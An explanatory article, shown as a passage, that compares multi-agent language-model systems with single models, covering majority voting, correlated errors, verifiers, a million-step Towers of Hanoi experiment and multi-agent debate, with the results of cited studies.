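# Multi-agent language-model systems compared with single models: what the experiments show

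## What is a multi-agent system, and what should it be compared with?

A multi-agent language-model system is a group of two or more AI agents that work on one task and exchange or combine their results. The agents may be different models or copies of the same one. Some developers have several agents answer a question and vote. Others have agents criticise one another's answers, give them roles such as planner, programmer and tester, or assign each of them part of a large task. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, trace the appeal of these systems to a comparison with people, who achieve far more together than alone. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models gain in the same way, and the results depend a good deal on what the team is compared with.

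### The basic vocabulary

A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that determine the strength of each connection in a neural network. The weights change during training but stay fixed when the model is in ordinary use.

Models read and write in tokens, units of roughly a short word or part of one. Companies usually charge by the token, and researchers count tokens to estimate inference compute, the computation used to answer rather than to train. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and even a single model working alone can solve harder problems when it has room to write more of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing share of recent progress to refinements after the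 initial training and to extra computation at the time of use.

A model's context is the text it can read at one time, including its instructions, the question, its earlier work and any material it has gathered. Context length is limited in every model, and when a long job exceeds the limit, the surrounding software has to cut or condense some of the text. Models can also miss a relevant fact in a long context.

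A tool is a program that a model can call, such as a web search, a calculator or a database of company filings. An agent is a language model run in a loop. It reasons about what to do, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats these steps until it finishes. An agent asked to find a company's profit margin might search for the annual report, open it, run a calculation and answer.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring them. The score is usually the share of tasks the system gets right. Benchmarks let researchers compare systems, but Bengio and colleagues warn that good results on them often overstate how useful a system will be in practice.

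### One loop or several

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, describe any agent system by four components, written S = (A, E, C, Ω). A is the set of agents. E is the environment they act on, such as a collection of websites or a folder of code. C is the communication pattern, which specifies who can send messages to whom. Ω is the orchestration rule, which determines how the system combines the agents' outputs, whether one agent can overrule the others, what they remember between rounds and when the work stops. A system is single-agent if A has one member and multi-agent if it has more.

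Under the same definition, an agent at each step has a history, hₜ, which begins with the task. It uses that history to choose an action, αₜ = π(hₜ), where π stands for the language model's decisions. The environment returns an observation, oₜ = E(αₜ), and the software adds the action and observation to the history, giving hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (αₜ, oₜ). A single-agent system has one history, which contains everything the agent has found, up to the context limit. A multi-agent system has several, and a fact in one agent's history reaches another agent only if a message includes it.

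Self-reflection does not count as a second agent. When an agent drafts an answer, is told to look for mistakes, and then revises the draft, the criticism takes place in the same loop and on the same history, so Kim and colleagues count one agent. Tool use does not add an agent either. But two copies of one model with separate contexts are two agents, even though their weights are identical. By the same test, an agent that calls another agent as a tool forms a multi-agent system with it, in which the caller is the lead agent and the other is its subagent.

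Tran and Kiela (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, where a single agent reasons within one context, while the members of a team each hold partial contexts and communicate by writing text to one another. A drawback of separation is that a message is shorter than the work behind it and may omit an important detail. Separation may also help, since agents that start apart can explore different approaches and check one another. Kim and colleagues call this a trade-off between context integration and diversity, and most experiments on agent teams test, directly or indirectly, which of the two matters more.

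### Five arrangements and one financial report

Kim and colleagues compare one single-agent arrangement with four kinds of team, and their names for the five are also useful for describing other researchers' experiments. To see how the five differ, suppose an investor wants a short report on a company's financial health. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a plain-language account of the same study, suggest that such work divides naturally into revenue trends, cost structures and market comparisons. Suppose also that revenue has risen by 20% in a year, which looks excellent, but the cost records show that the company bought a rival in June. Without the rival's sales, revenue rose by only 4%.

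A single agent studies the costs, then the revenue, then the market, and writes the report without exchanging messages with other agents. It already has the purchase of the rival in its context when it turns to the revenue figures, so it is well placed to discount them. However, it has to do everything in sequence, and its context fills up as it works.

In the independent arrangement, a revenue agent, a cost agent and a market agent work at the same time without communicating. Each sends its finished section to an aggregator, which assembles the report. The revenue agent praises growth of 20%, the cost agent mentions the purchase, and no agent connects the two. Kim and colleagues deliberately had their aggregator join the sections without comparing them or taking a vote, so that the arrangement would test parallel work with no error correction. Majority voting has the same structure, but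 every agent answers the same question and the aggregator chooses the most common answer.

In the centralized arrangement, a lead agent, which Kim and colleagues call an orchestrator, divides the request among three subagents. They send their findings back to it but not to one another. By comparing the cost and revenue findings, the lead agent can spot the problem and tell the revenue agent to recalculate without the rival's sales. In the study, this exchange could run for up to five rounds. Because everything passes through the lead agent, it can catch the subagents' errors but can also lose information they report.

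A decentralized team has no lead agent. The revenue, cost and market agents each send their findings to the other two, read what they receive, and revise their own. In the study, they do this for three rounds and then settle the answer by consensus. The revenue agent gets the information about the purchase directly from the cost agent and corrects its own section. Multi-agent debate, in which agents revise their answers after reading one another's, is a procedure of this type. Because every pair of agents has its own channel, n agents need n(n − 1)/2 channels, which is 3 for three agents and 45 for ten. A lead agent with ten subagents needs only ten channels.

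The hybrid arrangement keeps the lead agent and adds some direct contact among the subagents. The revenue agent can message the cost agent to check whether anything unusual happened in June, without going through the lead agent, which still assembles the report. Messages among the subagents add overhead, as do messages to and from the lead agent.

Systems outside this study do not always fit one of its five types. The main team in Tran and Kiela's experiments, for example, is a relay in which a planner splits the question into ordered steps, each worker passes its result to the next, and an aggregator writes the answer.

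### Better than what?

A claim that a team "outperforms a single model" can rest on any of three comparisons. The easiest one for the team to win is against a single model that responds once and stops. The team has usually used many more tokens than that model, so a win shows that the extra effort helped, but not that dividing it among agents did.

To separate the two, an experimenter can give the same model, working alone, the same budget as the team. Tran and Kiela do this with thinking tokens, which they define as the tokens of intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. But budgets that are equal in one unit can be unequal in another. Each member of a team has to read its own instructions and often the question as well, so a budget that excludes prompts leaves out some of the tokens the team uses. Kim and colleagues report equal totals of reasoning tokens, about 4,800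 per trial on average, yet their listed settings limit the single agent to ten steps and allow three centralized subagents up to 45 steps in total.

The remaining comparison is with the strongest single model available, regardless of which models the team uses. This is often the comparison that matters to a buyer, because a team of cheap models may do better than any of its members and still be a poor purchase if a better single model costs less.

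Each of these comparisons can also use different measures. Mieczkowski and colleagues observe that evaluations of teams mostly measure accuracy and largely neglect efficiency and cost. In their experiments they measure elapsed time and express it as a speedup, S(N) = T(1)/T(N), the time one agent needs divided by the time N agents need. A job that takes one agent 60 minutes and three agents 30 minutes has a speedup of 2. The faster job may well cost more, because three agents working at once use tokens at three times the rate of one.

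These invented results show how much the verdict can change. Four set-ups answer the same 100 questions about company accounts. Model A is cheap, and Model B is the strongest model on the market.

| Set-up | Correct answers out of 100 | Cost per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, one quick answer | 50 | 2 cents | 10 seconds |
| Team of four agents, all Model A | 62 | 12 cents | 40 seconds |
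| Model A alone, same budget as the team | 64 | 12 cents | 90 seconds |
| Model B alone | 70 | 10 cents | 60 seconds |

Someone who published only the top two rows could truthfully report that the team answered 12 more questions correctly. But the advantage disappears when Model A has an equal budget, and Model B is both more accurate than the team and cheaper. A user who needs an answer within 45 seconds and more than 50 correct answers in 100 should still choose the team, the only set-up in the table that meets both conditions. The gap between 62 and 64 is also too small to mean much, because another 100 questions could easily reverse it. Real studies face the same difficulty. On two software benchmarks, Kim and colleagues could afford only 20 tasks for each combination of model and arrangement, so each score was uncertain by roughly 20 percentage points either way.

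### Percentages and percentage points

The same difference can look larger or smaller depending on how an author reports it. In the invented table, the team moves from 50% correct to 62%. An author could correctly report this as a gain of 12 percentage points, which is the difference between the two scores, or as a relative gain of 24%, because 12 is 24% of the starting score of 50.

The best-known figure from Kim and colleagues, an improvement of 80.8%, is a relative gain. On a benchmark of financial questions, a single agent scored 0.349 and a centralized team scored 0.631, a difference of 28.2 percentage points. The same difference in points produces a larger relative gain when the starting score is low. On this benchmark, Anthropic models scored 0.280 as single agents and 0.636 in centralized teams, while OpenAI models scored 0.465 and 0.79. The gains were about 36 and 33 percentage points,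 or roughly 127% and 70% in relative terms.

Authors do not always say whether a difference is a relative change or a gap in percentage points, and both can appear in one sentence. Kim and colleagues report average success rates of 45.2% for hybrid teams and 46.3% for centralized ones. They describe the hybrid teams' shortfall first as 2.4%, which is the relative change, and then as 1.1%, which is the gap in percentage points. When a study reports both underlying scores, it is safest to compare those.

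## Does running many copies of one model and voting improve the answer?

The simplest agent team consists of copies of one model that do not communicate and choose an answer by majority vote. The copies can disagree because a language model picks each token partly at random. How random the choice is depends on a setting called temperature. At zero the model always picks the most likely token, and higher settings give more varied answers. Majority voting raises accuracy on many benchmarks, on some by more than 20 percentage points. But the gain levels off within a few dozen copies, and adding copies lowers accuracy on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong.

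### From self-consistency to "more agents"

Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google introduced this method, which they called self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They had four language models reason step by step, sampled 40 answers to each question from each model, and took the most common. They compared the result with a single answer for which the model chose the most likely token at each step. Voting raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic problems. The same model gained only 1.7 points on a set of commonsense questions, where it scored 79.0% without voting. UL2-20B, a much weaker model, scored zero with and without voting on a puzzle about joining the last letters of four words.

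*More Agents Is All You Need* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to more tasks and called every copy an agent, although in the basic method each copy gave one answer without tools. Voting among 40 copies raised Llama2-13B's accuracy on GSM8K from 35% to 59%. Llama2-70B, which has about five times as many weights, scored 54% with a single answer per question.

The small model needed about 15 copies to match the large one. Because computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, those 15 answers took nearly three times as much computation as one answer from the large model. Voting also raised Llama2-70B's score, to 74%, but on a chess task the model gained only one point, from 12% to 13%. Li and colleagues then built arithmetic problems of adjustable difficulty and found that the gain from voting grew with difficulty at first, then shrank once the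 problems became too hard for the model.

Voting can also work on complete agent runs. In *Aviary* (2024), agents used tools to answer multiple-choice questions in biology, and a vote among several runs added about 20 points on both benchmarks tested. The vote excluded failed and "unsure" runs.

These comparisons all set many answers against one. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) instead gave both sides the same limit of 960 generated tokens, for either one answer or three shorter ones combined. On MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, voting raised Llama 3.1 8B from 39.7% to 40.3% and Ministral 3 8B from 48.3% to 49.0%. On GSM8K, it raised Llama's score by 2 points but lowered Ministral's by 16, a loss that Hu and colleagues attribute to a badly chosen temperature. Three voters are few, and the small gains could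 be chance, since one test had 300 questions and the other 150. Still, they are much smaller than the gains reported in 2022.

### Why a vote can make things worse

Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that each copy is right with probability p, and that the copies are independent, so one copy's error makes another's no more likely. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is

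P(n, p) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = (n + 1)/2 to j = n,

where C(n, j) counts the ways to choose which j voters are right. With five voters and p = 0.60, the chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4², or 0.346. Four are right with probability 0.259 and all five with probability 0.078. The majority is therefore right about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for one voter. When p = 0.40, the same sum gives about 0.32. With 101 voters the two figures are about 0.98 and 0.02. Voting amplifies whichever answer the model already prefers.

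A benchmark contains questions of both kinds, and the total can move in either direction. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found that the accuracy of GPT-3.5 on several benchmarks rose and then fell as they added calls to the model. They reproduced the pattern in synthetic data, for instance with easy questions that each call gets right with probability 0.85 and hard ones with probability 0.40. If a test contains equal numbers of the two, the binomial formula gives these results:

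| Voters | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.646 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.645 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.622 |
| 101 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.510 |

After five votes, accuracy on the easy questions has almost stopped rising, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling. By 11 votes, the team does worse than one copy. Chen and colleagues derive a formula that predicts the best number of votes from the accuracy on easy questions, the accuracy on hard questions, and the share of questions that are easy. It gives about 4 in this example, and it matched the observed optimum in all of their synthetic tests.

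When a question has more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes, as long as it gets more than any other answer. If 30% of copies are right and the rest scatter evenly over seven wrong answers, a large vote will select the right one. Chen and colleagues give an opposite example from AVeriTeC, a set of factual claims to check. GPT-3.5 gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a large enough vote returns the wrong verdict almost every time.

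### Copies make the same mistakes

The binomial formula also assumes that a copy's chance of being right is the same on every question. In practice, copies of one model tend to succeed on the same questions and fail on the same questions. Survey statisticians have long dealt with a similar problem, since five people from one household reveal less about a country than five strangers do. Their correction gives an effective number of voters,

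n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where r is the correlation between two copies' correctness. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. Twenty voters with r = 0.3 are worth 20/6.7, or about three. Adding more hardly helps, because n_eff can never exceed 1/r, which is 3.3 in this case. An approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) turns the effective number into an accuracy. If each voter is right 60% of the time, 20 independent voters reach about 82%, while 20 with a correlation of 0.3 reach about 64%.

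Measured correlations are often higher than that. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, sampled models from three families on GSM8K and found that 32 answers gave 96–98% of the maximum effective number of voters. By the formula, that implies a correlation of about 0.5 and a ceiling of about two effective voters. Varying the wording of the prompt lowered the correlation by 16% on average across five models and 12 benchmarks. This helps only a little, since lowering the correlation from 0.50 to 0.42 raises the ceiling from 2.0 effective voters to 2.4.

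Mixing different models does not automatically make their votes independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel drawn from seven model families was worth about two independent votes. The most extreme case comes from finance, where *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 among three language-model calls on each trading decision. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected from independent voters of the same individual accuracy.

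But the effective number is easy to misread. Once the question is fixed, copies that receive an identical prompt are drawn independently. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, report that the dependence among attempts at a single problem is close to zero, and that the correlation comes from differences between problems. So r largely measures how much difficulty varies between problems, which also produced the rise and fall in the table.

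Bay and Yearick therefore use n_eff to describe how precisely repeated samples measure a model's accuracy, and treat the success of the vote separately. The mixed test above shows why. Its r is about 0.22, which allows at most 4.6 effective voters. Five independent voters with the test's average accuracy of 0.625 would score 0.72, but the vote on that test never exceeds 0.65 and falls towards 0.50 as voters are added.

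The formula can also underestimate how well voting works. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) treats it as a lower bound for open-ended tasks, because wrong answers there are scattered and a correct answer can win without a majority. According to *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026), two groups with the same average correlation can gain different amounts from voting, depending on how their votes are linked. A better guide to the limit of voting is the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this share the modal ceiling and estimate that voting accuracy comes close to it within a few dozen sampled answers.

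Agreement among copies of a model is weak evidence that their answer is correct. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the three Llama answers agreed on 127 of the 300 MuSiQue questions, but the shared answer was correct on only 52% of those.

### Finding the one right answer among fifty

Voting discards a correct answer that only a few copies give. A verifier, such as a set of software tests or a program that checks proofs, can rescue it. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

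1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Coverage, or pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each independent attempt has a probability p = 0.05 of being correct, coverage with k = 50 attempts is about 0.92. The model would therefore solve most problems if something could pick out the correct answer.

Even with a perfect verifier, 0.92 is an optimistic estimate for a whole benchmark, because a model with an average success rate of 0.05 usually does much better on some problems than on others. Suppose the model succeeds 10% of the time on half the problems and never on the other half. The average is still 0.05, but 50 attempts solve just under half the problems. Bay and Yearick prove that any such spread in difficulty lowers coverage below the value given by the simple formula.

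A verifier's errors limit how accurate the accepted answers can be. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, and each attempt has a probability p = 0.05 of being correct. Out of 50 attempts, it will accept on average 2.5 correct answers and 2.4 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about half the time, and making more attempts doesn't change that.

How close real systems come to the formula depends mostly on the subject. Bay and Yearick list the few areas that have a sound checker: code with a test suite, proofs in a proof assistant, and numerical answers with a known key. They add that even a test suite can pass a faulty program. In other areas, developers rely on a reward model (a model trained to score answers) or ask a language model to judge. Bay and Yearick quote earlier work by Brown and colleagues, in which coverage kept rising while majority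 voting and reward models "plateau beyond several hundred samples".

*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) measured how far majority voting falls short of a perfect choice among candidate answers, using 12,032 exam-style questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The researchers drew 128 answers per question from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and divided them into 16 groups, each of which voted for one answer. The best single group was right on 35.8% of questions, and the majority vote of the groups was right on 40.7%. At least one group was right on 44.7%, so a perfect verifier choosing among the groups would have added four points to the majority's score. A voting rule in which uncertain groups passed some of their weight to groups with similar reasoning gained 1.5 of those four points.

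Sakai and colleagues found that the model's own estimates of whether each answer was true were no better than guessing. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The model scored 0.47, while guessing gives 0.50. Stronger models may judge better, and this one is too small to settle the question.

Repeating a model's judgement does little to correct it because the ratings are correlated, as repeated answers are. On VerifyBench, where models accept or reject answers, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) finds that ten ratings by one model are equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. For the most correlated model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the figure from 1.116 to 1.123. Repeated sampling therefore works best when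 something other than the model can check the answers easily and reliably.

### Voting at every step of a long task

Voting on a final answer helps little when the task is a long chain of steps. A model that is right 99% of the time at each step completes 100 steps without error only 37% of the time, and it has essentially no chance of completing a million. Two faulty attempts will also rarely go wrong in the same way or agree on a complete solution. Voting after each step stops an error before it spreads. In 2024, Li and colleagues tried this on eight-step arithmetic problems and found that it beat voting on the final result.

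*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took voting much further, using the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks. In earlier tests, leading models working alone could solve the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

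In this system, each agent makes one move. It receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and it returns the next move and the resulting position. At every step, the system samples several copies of the agent until one answer has k more votes than any other, then passes the winning position to the next agent. It also discards responses that are very long or in the wrong format, since both tend to accompany confused reasoning.

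The mathematics of this race is simpler than that of a fixed vote. Assume one correct answer with probability p and one wrong answer with probability 1 − p. Every sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer k ahead has a mirror image that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The winning sequence contains k more correct votes than its mirror image and k fewer wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely. The step therefore succeeds with probability

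1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ),

and the whole task succeeds with this probability raised to the power of the number of steps. At p = 0.99 over 1,048,575 steps, a lead of two votes gives practically no chance of a perfect run. A lead of three gives about 34%, and a lead of four gives about 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer needs just one or two more votes in hand.

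Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, an inexpensive model that made about one error per thousand steps when its responses were of ordinary length. With k = 3, which required at least three million calls, the system made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. Part of the benefit probably came from the short contexts. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that models become more likely to err when their context contains their own earlier errors, and an agent that makes only one move has no earlier errors in its context.

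### What the million steps leave open

The experiment is a striking demonstration of error correction, but the agents did not have to work out a method, which is the hardest part of most long projects. The prompt gave them a complete one: if the last move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that does not involve it. Each agent only had to apply this rule to one position. Meyerson and colleagues say they were testing execution, not insight. In a preliminary experiment, they let agents decide how to split up multiplication problems and vote on the pieces. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of the six-digit ones. But multiplication also has a known procedure, and few business or research projects can be divided into steps that each have one right answer.

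The formula also depends on errors being nearly independent, and at step 10,241 they were not. The position listed each peg's disks from bottom to top, and several copies read one list backwards. They chose to move disk 13 onto disk 14, which was illegal because a much smaller disk was on top. The correct answer needed 18 votes to gain a sufficient lead, compared with about three at a typical step. It won partly by luck, because the copies that chose the illegal move wrote the resulting position in two different ways, which split their votes.

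One step that most copies misread in the same way is enough to ruin an otherwise perfect run, and raising k then makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Commercial claims often omit this problem. In *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Patel, Surendira and colleagues at the software company Lyzr calculate that five voters reduce a 5% error rate to 0.11%, assuming the voters' errors are independent. If every copy makes the same mistake on one task in a hundred, adding voters cannot bring the error rate below 1%.

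Meyerson and colleagues compared their multi-agent system with single models that had no tools. They describe their result as a "multi-agent advantage", a solution that no single-agent system could reach. But a single agent that can write and run code could turn the strategy in the prompt into a short program that produces all 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson and colleagues accept that code would solve the puzzle and reply that they chose it to study how far language-model steps can scale. The puzzle is a fair choice for that purpose, but the result does not show that a million small agents are a better way to solve it than one agent with a programming tool.

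## Does letting agents debate add anything to voting?

A majority vote counts only the agents' final answers, not their reasoning. In multi-agent debate, the agents read one another's reasoning and revise their answers before they vote. If sound arguments persuade agents more often than faulty ones do, debate should correct some answers that most agents got wrong at first. This does happen in experiments, but on many questions agents also abandon a right answer after reading the others' reasoning. As a result, debate often beats a single answer but seldom does much better than a vote among the same agents, and it uses several times as much computation.

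### How a debate runs

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Several copies of a model answer a question independently. Each copy then receives the others' full answers, with a prompt to use them as advice in revising its own. After a fixed number of rounds, a majority vote settles any remaining disagreement.

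Du and colleagues had three copies of ChatGPT debate their answers over two rounds of revision. Accuracy on short arithmetic expressions rose from 67% for a single answer to 82% with debate. On the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, debate scored 85%, compared with 77% for a single answer and 81% for a vote among three copies without debate. The study used about 100 questions per task, so the four-point lead over voting could be chance.

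One of their problems is about a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. That makes 140 rubies, 280 emeralds and 595 gems in all. An agent that misreads the last clause and doubles the diamonds instead gets 350 emeralds and a total of 665. These two invented debates show what can happen next:

| | Opening answers | After one revision | After two revisions |
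|---|---|---|---|
| Debate corrects the error | A 595, B 665, C 665 | A 595, B 595, C 665 | All 595 |
| Debate spreads the error | A 595, B 595, C 665 | A 595, B 665, C 665 | All 665 |

In the top row, agent B reads A's working, checks it against the question and sees that "twice" refers to the rubies. C does the same one round later. In the bottom row, C states its mistake confidently and B accepts it without going back to the question. A, now outnumbered, changes its answer too. A vote on the opening answers would have been wrong in the top row and right in the bottom one. Debate therefore improves on voting only if it overturns more wrong majorities than right ones.

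### Matching the number of answers

A debate in which three agents answer once and revise twice produces nine answers, but Du and colleagues compared it with a vote among three. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reran the experiment with the same prompt on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions. Debate scored 83.0%, about the same as a vote among three answers (82.5%). Voting scored 85.3% with six answers and 88.2% with nine, so debate did about five points worse than a vote with the same number of answers.

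Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, also found that debate did worse than other ways of prompting a model, but they attributed much of the gap to debate's sensitivity to settings. When they changed the prompt to specify how readily the agents should agree with one another, one debate method went from the worst of those they tested to the best, ahead of majority voting. This result favours debate, but a developer needs questions with known answers to find the right setting.

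Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, made a broader comparison. They gave teams of five agents seven benchmarks: arithmetic expressions, GSM8K, professional medicine, formal logic, commonsense questions, choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage, and picking the more helpful or harmless of two texts. Each team consisted of copies of one small model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B. The vote simply counted the five opening answers. These are the average scores across the seven benchmarks:

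| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote of five | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, all read all, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, all read all, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Debate, each reads only some, two rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Debate through a central agent, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting has the higher average in both columns, but Qwen's whole lead comes from the arithmetic expressions, on which voting scored 99% and the two-round debate 76%. Without that benchmark, Qwen averages 73.2% with voting and 73.4% with debate, while Llama still scores about 2.5 points higher with voting. With larger models, the two methods nearly tie. On GSM8K, copies of Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.3% by voting and 94.0% in their best debate. With three GPT-4 agents, voting and one round of debate scored within one point of each other on each of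 four benchmarks.

Choi and colleagues also found that some of debate's apparent benefit can come from how software extracts the answers. Debate beat voting on GSM8K by 75.3% to 67.0% when they used an earlier study's method of extracting the final number, which marked many correct answers wrong. When they told the agents to write the final answer in a fixed format, voting beat debate by 94.0% to 88.7%.

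### The martingale argument

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for these results. Their model works like an urn of marbles, with one colour for each possible answer. An agent answers by drawing a marble at random and putting it back. It then reads every answer from that round, including its own, and adds one marble of the matching colour for each.

Suppose an agent's urn holds A marbles, of which a stand for the right answer, so that its belief in the right answer is p = a/A. If it reads n answers and c of them are right, its new belief is

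p′ = (a + c) / (A + n).

When all the agents have the same belief p, the expected number of right answers among the n is np. Putting np in place of c, and pA in place of a, gives the expected new belief:

E[p′] = (pA + np) / (A + n) = p.

If five agents each have an urn with three marbles for the right answer and two for a wrong one, each answers correctly with probability p = 0.6. If all five answer correctly, their belief in the right answer rises to 0.8, and if only one does, it falls to 0.4. The average over all possible outcomes is still 0.6, which makes the belief a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. A vote after this round is right 67% of the time, against 68% for a vote before it, because all five agents have updated on the same chance set of answers and now tend to be wrong together.

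The result requires that the agents each agent reads hold, on average, the same belief as it does. This is true when identical agents all read one another, but it can fail when each agent reads only its neighbours in a line or a ring, or when the agents start with different beliefs. If agents with different starting beliefs all read one another and their urns hold the same number of marbles, the group's pooled belief is still a martingale.

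A more important assumption is that every answer adds one marble, however good the argument for it. Debate is supposed to help because a correct derivation persuades better than a faulty one, but the model rules this out. The theorem therefore describes agents that only count how many others gave each answer, and it takes an experiment to find out whether real agents also weigh the arguments.

Choi and colleagues describe the average accuracy of individual agents as essentially flat from round to round. This was true on most benchmarks once the debate had begun, but the accuracy of Qwen agents on formal logic fell from 49% in the first round to 40% in the fifth. On arithmetic, a Qwen agent working alone scored 81%, while debating agents averaged 54% in the first round. If accuracy followed a martingale, it would not change on average, so debate did more harm on these tests than the theory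 predicts.

Debate works much better when agents can't abandon correct answers. When Choi and colleagues froze each agent's answer as soon as it was correct, Qwen's average rose to about 83%. This method requires an answer key, so the result is only an upper limit. In a version that needs no key, agents kept or copied the previous round's majority answer. That version reached about 76%, slightly below plain voting.

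### Revision without discussion

Debate lets agents read each other's answers and also gives them a chance to revise their own. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) separated these two effects. Teams of ten copies of a small model answered each question and then revised their answers twice. In the debate condition, each agent saw the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine. In the self-correction condition, each agent saw only its own previous answer. In a further control, each agent saw reasoning about unrelated problems. All three conditions ended in a vote among the ten agents, so the self-correcting agents also formed a team, but they never communicated.

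On GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and stranger numbers, the scores were:

| Model | Single attempt | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |

The Qwen scores are based on 1,017 questions and the others on 100, with three runs of each. Llama's small differences could be due to chance, but Ministral's drop is too large for that. Qwen did better after reading about unrelated problems than after reading its peers' work on the same problem. On MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, debate scored 3 to 6 points lower than self-correction for all three models and used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens.

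Part of the Qwen and Llama teams' gains over a single attempt may come simply from writing more. The single-attempt prompt asked for at most four lines. When one agent was allowed to write more and told to check its work, Qwen's score on GSM-Hard rose to 43.5% and Llama's to 40.0%, but Ministral's fell to 18.7%.

### Why agents give way

Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of the damage to conformity. Developers train models on human ratings, which tend to reward agreement with the user, and the trained models often defer to opinions in their prompt. In a debate, the prompt contains the other agents' answers, and several may repeat the same mistake. Each agent that switches to the mistaken answer enlarges the majority the others see in the next round. Mistakes that were partly independent become shared, which removes the advantage that voting depends on.

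Qwen's results on MMLU-Hard fit this account. In the last round, 85.5% of agents gave the answer that had been most common among their peers. This is weak evidence by itself, because following the majority is sensible when the majority is right. But agreement within the team was higher after debate than after self-correction (90% against 82%), while accuracy was lower (61% against 67%). The agents' stated confidence averaged 95% and was only 1.4 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so it was little use for spotting errors.

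Reading a few peers' answers is enough to make agents conform. On GSM-Hard, Qwen agents adopted the majority answer 69% of the time after reading two peers and 73% after reading nine. A larger Qwen model with 32 billion weights did so 95% of the time. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this conformity to training, but they did not test any model without that training, so they have not established the cause.

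Ministral failed differently on GSM-Hard. Its agents abandoned a right answer 70% of the time after reading their peers' responses, yet they agreed with one another less than under self-correction. The extra text seems to have confused them rather than persuaded them. In 100 cases self-correction succeeded where debate failed, and in 56 of those most of the debating agents had been right before the exchange.

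### What better-designed debates recover

A fair point in defense of debate is that these experiments test one design. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, finds that researchers have settled by convention on fixed teams in which every agent reads every message word for word and a vote decides. They have not systematically compared the alternatives.

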